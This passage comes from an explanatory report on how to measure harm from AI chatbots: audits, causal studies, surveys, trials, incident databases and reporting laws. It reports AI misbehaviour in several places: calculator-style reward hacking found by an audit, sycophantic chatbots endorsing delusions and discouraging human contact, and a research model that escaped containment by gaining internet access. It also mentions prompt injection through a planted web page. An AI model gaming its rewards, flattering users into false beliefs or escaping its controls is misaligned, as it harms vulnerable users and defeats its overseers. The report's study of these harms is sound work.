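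Finding calculator hacking is one success, and a search that finds only one novel failure in five would still pass a single test 20% of the time. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, at roughly 4 times the rate the audit was meant to detect in GPT-5.2 and 12 times in GPT-5.4. The result is also weak evidence about failures that depend on a new tool, because conversations from before the tool existed may never prompt the model to use it. Williams and colleagues warn that finding deceptive behaviour often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

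More tests of this kind would help, and the material for them exists. OpenAI could run its audit on conversations from the GPT-4o update, and Wu has published reports on all 22 incidents. But such tests can only use failures that somebody eventually found, so they favour findable failures. Newer models may also have been trained on accounts of well-known cases, which would make finding those cases again weaker evidence.

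A third method needs no list of failures at all, only two independent audits of the same system. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one audit finds 12 failure modes, another finds 10, and 6 appear in both. The second audit found half of the first audit's modes. If it finds half of all modes, its 10 imply a total of 20:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

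Together, the two audits found 16 different failure modes, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the total uncertain, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

The calculation assumes that finding a mode in one audit makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Real audits probably violate this, because both easily find common and obvious failures. The worst case is when both audits miss the same kinds of failure. Suppose the system has 30 failure modes, but neither audit can detect 10 of them, perhaps because both look for unhappy users. The audits can still find 12 and 10 of the other 20 modes, with 6 in common. The estimate is again 20, but 14 modes remain unseen instead of 4.

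Using very different methods makes shared blind spots less likely, but it can make the estimate too high. If one audit follows user complaints and the other reads agents' traces, each will tend to find failures the other would usually miss. If both audits found only 2 of the same failures instead of 6, the estimated total would rise to 60, even if the true number were far lower.

Someone must also decide whether two audits have found the same failure. One may report that the assistant praises poor work and the other that it endorses risky plans, and reviewers could reasonably count these as one failure mode or two. If they decided that 2 of the 6 matches were actually different failures, the estimated total would rise from 20 to 30. Such judgments are not very reliable even with careful descriptions. In a test by Huang and colleagues, people who were shown a failure with a similar but incorrect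 description rejected the description only 83% of the time.

Developers could still learn from the comparison if they fixed the matching rules in advance and reported the overlap along with the findings. A small overlap would be a clear sign that neither audit was close to complete, or that the two covered different things. A large overlap is harder to interpret, especially if both audits use the same model as a judge, and the estimated total is then best treated as a minimum.

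## Whether use of the system harmed someone

Counting failures, forecasting them and finding new ones all concern what a system did, and don't establish whether anyone was harmed. Use of a system harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Logs can't record what would have happened to that person without the system, because it didn't happen.

Suppose the father in the pharmacy example takes the ibuprofen and is hospitalized with internal bleeding. If his daughter would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, who would have warned her, the assistant harmed him. If she would otherwise have bought ibuprofen at a supermarket, he would have bled anyway. The transcript is the same in both cases. The assistant's answer is a safety failure either way because it created a serious risk, and the pharmacy has good reason to fix it without knowing which case occurred. But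 measuring how much harm a product does, or whether a safeguard prevents any, requires estimating what would have happened otherwise.

Monitors mostly count things that are easier to observe, and that people readily take for harm.

| What a monitor counts | Example | Why it is not yet harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of distress | A user writes that they want to die | The distress may have begun long before the conversation |
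| Undesired answer | The assistant agrees that the user's family would be better off without them | The user may ignore it, or may have believed it already |
| Policy violation | The assistant writes a sexually explicit story against its developer's rules | Nobody may be worse off for reading it |

Harm can also follow a conversation that no grader would flag, for example when someone finds a chatbot so comforting that they put off seeing a doctor.

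### From a conversation to an outcome

Before a conversation with an assistant harms someone, the person describes a problem, the assistant answers, and the person comes to believe something or acts on the answer. Usage logs contain the person's description of the problem and the assistant's answer. They show what the person believed or did only when the person mentions it, and they hardly ever show what happened afterward, because someone who has lost a job or gone to hospital has little reason to come back and tell the chatbot.

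Even the opening message can be hard to interpret, which is why Rao and colleagues list user intent as a gap. A question about methods of suicide may come from a novelist, a nurse or a person in danger.

Sharma and colleagues designed their study of Claude around this problem. They distinguish disempowerment potential from actualized disempowerment, in which a conversation did distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion measures only potential. Where a conversation had at least moderate potential, a grader also looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief, or regretted something the assistant had written or advised. It found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because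 of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and immediately regretted it.

These cases are about as close to evidence of harm as a log can get. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since many users never return to describe what happened and most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it. That is plausible but not certain, because false positives inflate the estimates. The cases also don't show what would have happened without the AI. Someone who regrets an AI-drafted message to an ex-partner might have written a worse one alone, and users who came to believe in elaborate plots against them often already had suspicions.

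Users' ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm, as they were with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted in ways inconsistent with their own values, probably because the grader identified many of those cases by the user's regret.

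*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary use more broadly, with 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and helps show where a mistake could matter. Of the conversations that contained a task to assess, 44% were consequential, meaning the work affected outsiders or was hard to undo, and another 12% were high-stakes. Users copied Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the most trivial conversations and 13% of the high-stakes ones, so people seem to take more care when the stakes are higher. About half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and users tried to fix it in 78.7% of those. Mistakes that users notice and dispute are probably less dangerous than mistakes that pass without comment.

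The study has no data on outcomes. The researchers received only grouped data, so they could not follow any one conversation or see what users changed after closing the chat. Anthropic had also removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total but may include some of the most dangerous. The team checked its grading instructions for each attribute against ten public conversations, found 56% accuracy, and revised the instructions until they reached 100% on the same sample. This is weak evidence of how accurate the instructions are on a quarter of a million conversations.

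### Why a million distressed users do not settle it

OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT may have made some of them worse, kept some of them alive, or made no difference. People may seek out a chatbot because they are already in distress, so the estimate does not establish that ChatGPT caused it.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), by Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Their most common reason for using it, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Without the chatbot, then, some of these people would have talked to a friend and others would have told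 no one. The same chatbot answers could harm the first group, by replacing those conversations, and help the second.

Even if researchers could find out who later attempted suicide, comparing users with non-users could give the wrong answer. In the hypothetical population below, the chatbot cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, but distressed people are much more likely to use it.

| Group | People | Attempts in a year | Rate |
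|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, use the chatbot | 50,000 | 750 | 1.5% |
| Distressed, do not use it | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Not distressed, use it | 80,000 | 60 | 0.075% |
| Not distressed, do not use it | 820,000 | 820 | 0.1% |
| All users | 130,000 | 810 | 0.62% |
| All non-users | 870,000 | 1,820 | 0.21% |

Suppose a chatbot lowers the risk of suicide attempts for both distressed and non-distressed people, but distressed people are more likely to use it. Users could still attempt suicide at three times the rate of non-users. Epidemiologists call this confounding. Researchers could remove it in this example by comparing distressed users only with distressed non-users, but they would need to know who was distressed before using the chatbot. NIST found that monitors know little about users' characteristics, which makes this comparison difficult. Even with a questionnaire, matching rarely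 removes all the bias, because distress varies in degree and the most distressed people may be the most likely to use the chatbot.

Randomly assigning who gets the chatbot removes this problem, because the groups will on average be equally distressed at the start. A difference in attempts too large to be chance must then come from the chatbot. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 distressed people in each group. A trial of people who are not distressed would need about 220,000 in each group.

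### What surveys of users add

Surveys can cover the steps that logs leave out, because researchers can ask people what they did and how they felt afterwards. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% of participants found their conversations helpful often or very often, and 3.0% found them harmful that often. People who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits as other participants but more downsides, including more reliance on the chatbot and more experiences they called harmful or destabilizing.

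Just over half of the participants had seen a chatbot encourage or normalize something harmful, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce an ungrounded belief. The share was 44% among those without active suicidal thoughts and 67% among those with them. Among people who had spent time as psychiatric inpatients, it was 19 of 21. The share did not rise with how often people used AI, which counts against the theory that more exposure does more damage. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the chatbot's behaviour made people worse or people in a worse state steered conversations toward subjects that chatbots handle badly. The survey also depends on people recognizing that a belief was ungrounded, and it could not include anyone who had died or was too ill to take part.

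Following the same people over time helps establish which came first, the use or the harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left, and those who left may have been doing much better or much worse than those who stayed. Participants were also not randomly assigned to seek companionship, so a divorce or illness during the year could have caused both the heavier use and the unhappiness.

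*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 accounts from people who say a chatbot harmed them. Common outcomes in these accounts include hospital admission and job loss. Because the sample is self-selected, it cannot show how often such harm occurs, and it provides no comparison group.

### What the randomized trials found

Several trials have randomly assigned people to chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best known, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of using the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

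On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, and also socialized slightly less with other people. All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season might have.

In the trial's most quoted result, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so this part of the study is observational, like a survey. A bad fortnight, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot.

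Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, and the voice groups had somewhat better results after the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment is questionable because the voice versions led people to talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). Adjusting for something the treatment changed removes part of the treatment's effect and can reintroduce the bias that random assignment eliminated.

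*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to having a comparison group that used no chatbot. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user. In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single conversation and returned a month later.

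The relationship-seeking versions were 11 percentage points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people were about 6 points sadder to say goodbye to them. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, in which people keep seeking something even as they enjoy it less. The result is a better warning sign than the correlations with heavy use because the warmth of each person's chatbot was randomly assigned. However, it is still evidence about attachment, which may or may not lead to harm.

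In *Tailored to you*, a shorter trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots had information about the user from a questionnaire or earlier sessions, and others did not. Several attitudes, including how close people felt to the AI, changed over the week mainly through repeated exposure, whether or not the chatbot had this information. But the trial had no comparison group that did not chat at all, so some of that change could have come from answering similar questions five days in a row.

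None of these trials is large enough to detect a change in a rare outcome. If the trial by Fang and colleagues had recruited only people with a 2% yearly risk of attempting suicide, one or two attempts would have occurred during its 28 days. Linking data on chatbot use to hospital or death records would let researchers follow far more people at much lower cost, but no published study appears to have done so as of early December 2026.

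### Why driverless cars are easier to judge

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million of their driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

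Waymo's own analysis, from September 2026, covers about 271 million miles and gives a very similar figure, an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, according to Fakti.bg's *Waymo claims its autonomous taxis are involved in 95% fewer serious accidents*.

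Companies that run driverless cars generally have to report minor incidents that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. To compare the cars with human drivers, the IIHS researchers therefore read through 736 reported crashes and judged that only 22% were of a kind a reasonable person would report. The result also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The average human driver is also the wrong comparison for some passengers, who would otherwise have taken a bus.

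A chatbot developer's count of conversations is the equivalent of miles driven, but outsiders seldom see it. ConsumerAffairs notes that IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because the company volunteers its driverless mileage, which its competitors do not have to disclose. The comparison also needs a count of harms and a baseline, and both are missing for chatbots. A crash happens at a known place and time and usually involves the car in an obvious way. But if someone attempts suicide three weeks after a conversation with a chatbot, the hospital may not know that a chatbot was involved. It is also unclear whether the baseline, which for cars is a human driver, should be a therapist, a friend, a search engine or nobody, and whether the chatbot looks safe or dangerous could depend on that choice.

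### Harm that is thinly spread or slow to appear

Chatbots have so many users that a very small effect on each could add up to a great deal of harm. If an illness affects 100 in every 100,000 people a year, and using a chatbot raises that to 101, then 800 million users would have 8,000 extra cases a year on top of the 800,000 that would have happened anyway. No doctor could tell which patients were the extra 8,000, and a randomized trial would need about 158 million people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

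Researchers can detect small effects more easily on a continuous scale, such as a depression score. A trial with about 6,300 people in each group could detect a shift of a twentieth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score worsens by that amount, the share of people in the worst condition, beyond a cut-off three standard deviations from the original mean, rises by 18%, from 135 to 159 per 100,000, even though most readers would dismiss a shift of that size.

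An average can also hide harm. Suppose a chatbot improves the mood of 99% of its users by a twentieth of a standard deviation and worsens the mood of the other 1% by a full standard deviation. A trial would report a small average benefit. If 500 people in the trial used the chatbot, about five would be badly affected, too few to stand out from the ordinary variation in mood among the rest. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, benefits were similar for everyone but downsides were greater for people with suicidal thoughts, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

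Using these systems also has real benefits, and any estimate of harm that leaves them out will be misleading. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week controlled trial in which students who used a chatbot built to support well-being reported more positive feelings at the end than the control group, by a third of a standard deviation. This result may not hold for a general assistant. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 61% of participants who considered it very important to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges said that AI often helped them do so.

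If a chatbot prevents 300 suicide attempts and causes 100, a perfect trial would show 200 fewer attempts. The result would be the same if the chatbot had prevented 200 and caused none, so no one could tell from the trial that 100 people were harmed. A public health agency might care mainly about the total, but a court or the family of one of the 100 needs evidence about a particular person, which such a trial does not provide.

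Some harms take longer to develop than any of the trials lasted. A person who relies on a chatbot for help with every difficult conversation may lose the habit of handling them without it, but perhaps only after years. Workers could lose skills in the same way. Shao and colleagues found that Claude did some teaching in 67% of the conversations they assessed for it, but they could not measure whether users learned anything or just relied on the answers.

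Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, which is the barrier to long-term tracking that Rao and colleagues list. To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues therefore had to use more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. In these, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what users discussed does not explain all of it. Newer models may have behaved worse, users may have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations using the data they had. Long-term studies are also difficult because developers replace models every few months. A five-year study would measure the combined effect of a dozen or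 more models, most of them withdrawn by the time it reported.

### Studies that could answer the causal question

The most practical experiment would compare two chatbot responses to people in distress. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely than the others to contact a professional. Those whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. These are only correlations, but a developer could randomize which suggestion comes first, then ask users a week later whether they had talked to anyone. ChatGPT has more than enough users with signs of suicidal planning for such a trial. Many clinicians would presumably accept either suggestion, so neither group would get care that the researchers believed to be worse. The trial would show which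 response is better, but not whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

To answer that question, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot, but they can hardly withhold a free and popular product from anyone. They could instead offer a random half of the participants something that makes them use it more, such as a paid subscription, though this weakens the comparison. If the offer raises the share of distressed people who use the chatbot from 40% to 60%, the difference in attempts between the groups is only a fifth of the chatbot's real effect. The study would then need about 270,000 people per group instead of the 11,000 in the earlier calculation.

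Changes that a company makes for its own reasons can sometimes substitute for an experiment. Suppose a developer launches a companion feature in one region a year before another, and a fifth of the first region's 10 million people use it. If the region normally has 10,000 suicide attempts a year and the feature cuts users' risk by a quarter, there should be about 500 fewer attempts. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 100, so researchers could detect the effect in hospital statistics without reading any conversations. A 1% cut in risk would mean only 20 fewer attempts, too few to distinguish from chance. Researchers would also have to rule out other changes that occurred in only one of the regions.

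For rare or slow harms, the strongest design short of a very large trial is probably a cohort study. Researchers would measure people's mental health before they began using a chatbot heavily, record how they used it, and follow them for years through their medical records. Confounding would remain a problem, but the baseline would make it much smaller than in any current survey.

Ethics committees rightly limit what researchers can do to people at risk, but these limits can leave some harms unmeasured. In a pilot for the DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this before the main trial. They had little choice, but the trial then could not measure the effects of that behaviour. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that clinical trials of mental health chatbots also tend to exclude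 people in acute danger, although it matters most for these people whether the chatbots cause harm. Approval can be slow even for low-risk research. One attendee at the NIST workshops complained that an organisation can take months to clear a study that is formally exempt from full ethical review.

Developers have records of which version of the chatbot each user had and what it said to them, while hospitals and registries have records of who became ill or died. A study of serious harm needs both sets of records for the same people, and their consent to link them. People who consent may differ from those who refuse in ways that affect the result.

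## What counts as an incident, and what incident reports can show

Without studies that link chatbot use to medical records, the public learns about serious harm mostly from individual cases that users, journalists or companies report. Researchers collect these cases in databases, and some laws now require developers to report them. An event counts as an incident only once someone has identified it, so incident reports leave out failures that nobody notices.

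### Incidents, near misses, flaws and vulnerabilities

In the pharmacy example, the father's internal bleeding would be an incident. If a pharmacist at the collection counter saw the warfarin on his record and stopped the sale, that would be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. A flaw is a condition in the system that can lead to bad effects, such as the assistant's tendency to overlook a drug that a customer mentions only in passing. The flaw exists even if no customer triggers it. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example by planting text on a product page to make the assistant order the wrong tablets.

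People who work on incident reporting do not all define an incident the same way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The three best-known public collections show how much the definition matters.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor only for events in which an AI system led to actual harm. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard" (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). The AI Incident Database, which has human editors and accepts submissions from volunteers and researchers, uses different rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts near harm as an incident,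 but only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a built-in safeguard worked as designed, the event usually doesn't qualify. The guide classifies a risk that has not yet led to a specific event as an "issue". MIT's AI Incident Tracker has no cases of its own and uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity.

The table applies these definitions to four invented cases.

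| Case | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist stops the sale at the counter | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Included and rated for severity |
| The pharmacy's own safety filter blocks the order | Arguably a hazard | Usually neither incident nor near harm | Absent |
| Researchers show that a planted web page could trigger wrong orders, but nobody has tried it on a real pharmacy | Hazard | Issue | Absent |
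| A study finds that 1 in 1,000 answers about drugs misses an interaction, but identifies no patient | Possibly a hazard | Issue | Absent |

Someone counting incidents would therefore find none of these in the OECD monitor and one in the AI Incident Database. Whether a failure counts as an incident can also depend on whether it had consequences. Atherton and McGregor treat an invented legal citation as a product error while it stays in a private draft, and as an incident once a lawyer files it in court. One of their examples is a bankruptcy motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in 2026.

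The collections also differ in how they count one event over time. The OECD's system scans news articles and groups those about the same event, but only for four days. The OECD warns that the system will probably misclassify later articles as a separate event. It could therefore count a death in March and the family's lawsuit in September as two incidents, whereas editors at the AI Incident Database would add the lawsuit to the original record.

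Severity ratings are even less reliable. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity, corrected for chance with a version of Cohen's kappa, was 0.31, which the researchers class as only "fair". Several language models agreed at least that well with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion. That makes the models about as consistent as a person, but the experts' agreement is a weak standard, and ten incidents are too few to show how the models handle unusual cases. A different rater could easily produce a different trend in "severe" incidents by year.

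### How a failure becomes a report

Before a failure appears in any of these collections, someone has to notice the harm, attribute it to an AI system, have a reason to report it and know where to send the report. Cases drop out at every step. The figures below are invented to show how two equally common failures can end up with very different report counts.

| Step | A coding agent deletes a database | An assistant misses a drug interaction |
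|---|---|---|
| Cases of harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices the harm | 900 | 300 |
| They attribute it to the AI system | 810 | 150 |
| They have a reason to report it | 162 | 15 |
| They know where to report it, and do | 32 | 3 |

The database would contain over ten times as many deletions as missed interactions, so a reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that coding agents were the bigger problem.

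Some harms are easier to notice than others. A company soon notices that it has lost its database, but a patient may blame an illness on age or bad luck rather than on an AI system. Errors in Wu's small personal system went unnoticed for up to 60 days, even though one attentive person read much of the output.

Attribution is difficult because AI is often one cause among several. Atherton and McGregor ask editors whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Even randomized trials struggle to answer this counterfactual question, and an editor has to settle it from a news story. Their guide therefore describes its records as documented allegations.

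People also need a reason to report. A customer who gets a refund may feel the matter is closed, and a deployer that reports its own failure may invite a lawsuit or bad publicity. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance may make deployers less afraid of regulators, but it does not stop a customer from suing.

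Even people willing to report an incident may not know where to send the report. One attendee at the NIST workshops asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability, and Rao and colleagues found no settled answer. Most security teams have a channel for vulnerabilities, but a chatbot that encourages a delusion isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense.

An incident usually also needs press coverage to enter the public databases. Daniel Atherton told Time that reporters cover only a subset of real incidents and that people submit only some of those to the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor warn in their guide that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories are likely to be overrepresented. Harm inside private organisations or during ordinary administration tends to be missing.

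### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations or users. Incident databases don't have one, and their numerator is incomplete. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use a system, how often its use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. Roughly:

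recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

Suppose a database records 100 chatbot incidents one year and 300 the next. If use doubled and journalists became 50% more likely to cover each case, the count would triple (2 × 1.5) even if the chatbots were as safe as before.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately, then comparing their trends. An analyst starts with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The trend is "escalating" if harm grows faster than use and use is not shrinking, and "mitigating" if use grows while harm per use falls. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

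Comparing trends removes the effect of under-reporting only if the chance that an incident is reported stays about the same. In the example above, an analyst who assumed this chance was constant would conclude that harm per use had risen by half. News interest in AI has not been constant, so this is a serious weakness in any trend based on press coverage. The label "mitigating" can also mislead, because harm per user falls when a chatbot gains millions of low-risk users, even if its safeguards have not improved.

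The paper's case study shows how unreliable the numbers are. The researchers wanted to know how many conversations with American users involved chatbots encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. They found two matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But one record can describe many cases, and their estimate of the number of recorded cases rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

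Almost all of that increase must come from three records that each describe many people. One was based on an American Psychological Association warning about chatbots on Character.AI, and another on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. Six of the other records concerned individuals, and three described safety tests that may not have involved real users. The increase therefore mostly reflects what organisations chose to publish in 2025. Estimates of how many users show signs of distress, such as OpenAI's from October 2025, also don't count bad replies, so even the lower end of the range is a doubtful minimum for harm.

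Under the October 2026 editorial guide, aggregate studies without identifiable events count as issues, and failures confined to testing are usually excluded. Repeating the search under those rules could produce a much smaller number for the same year.

### What drug regulators do with similar data

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that have the same defects. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, many cases go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug. Regulators therefore don't read them as rates. They look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, using measures such as the proportional reporting ratio:

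ratio = (share of the drug's reports that mention the side effect) / (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one assistant, 30 of which involve self-harm, and 2,000 reports about other assistants, 100 of which involve self-harm. The shares are 15% and 5%, so the ratio is 3. An analyst can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use each assistant, and it stays the same if the press writes proportionally more about every kind of incident involving the first assistant.

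The ratio does change if the press writes more about one kind of harm. Suppose a widely reported lawsuit prompted 20 of those 30 self-harm reports. Without them, the assistant would have had 10 among 180 reports, or 5.6%, and a ratio of 1.1, so publicity alone would have created the signal. For this reason, drug regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, usually with medical records or a study that has a proper denominator.

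AI incident reporting lacks much of what makes reporting work for drugs. A drug report names a substance and usually a dose, while a report about a chatbot may give only a brand name that has covered a dozen models. Drug manufacturers also have a general legal duty to pass on serious suspected reactions, whereas AI developers' duties are much narrower.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest rules. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect the search for causes, which is a sensible rule for products that change every few weeks.

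The EU AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes the most capable models. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets specific deadlines for meeting this requirement. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

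In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of frontier models.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
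| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents involving the model | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
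| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents of a similarly serious kind | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

The first rule has "little practical effect" because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It did so in July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) delays these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but does not change the start date for incident reports. Providers must therefore report incidents with high-risk systems before the classification rules apply. Under the same amendment, reports go to the AI Office instead of national authorities when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, with some exceptions.

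Suppose the father in the pharmacy example is hospitalized for bleeding. SB 53 would not apply, because its threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The pharmacy's assistant may not count as high-risk in Europe. The model's developer might have to report the case to the AI Office, but only if it learned of the case, and nobody involved has an obvious reason to tell the developer.

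Mengesha and colleagues criticize the European rules because reports go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them. California keeps individual reports confidential too, although from 2027 the state must publish an annual summary without names. Researchers may therefore have to keep relying on newspapers even as regulators collect better evidence.

International commitments are weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without a deadline or an agreed threshold, it would be hard to show that a signatory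 had broken the promise. An alert is also of limited use if it arrives after other developers have released similar models.

### A model that reached the internet

In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, describes the pause and new controls. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

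No customer could have reported this event, because it happened inside the company. It also doesn't fit well into the existing categories. Under the OECD's definitions, it would be a hazard at most, unless it harmed someone. It would qualify for the AI Incident Database only if the access could readily have led to harm and something other than a built-in safeguard prevented that harm. California's category for loss of control requires a death or injury. So an event can be serious enough for a leading developer to stop its most important work for eleven days and still fall outside most definitions of an incident.

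Other developers would benefit most from knowing how staff detected the access, how long it had lasted by then, and which control failed. A reporting form with fields for those three facts would be useful even for events that harmed nobody.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Courts and regulators can compel companies to hand over records that journalists and database editors can only request. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

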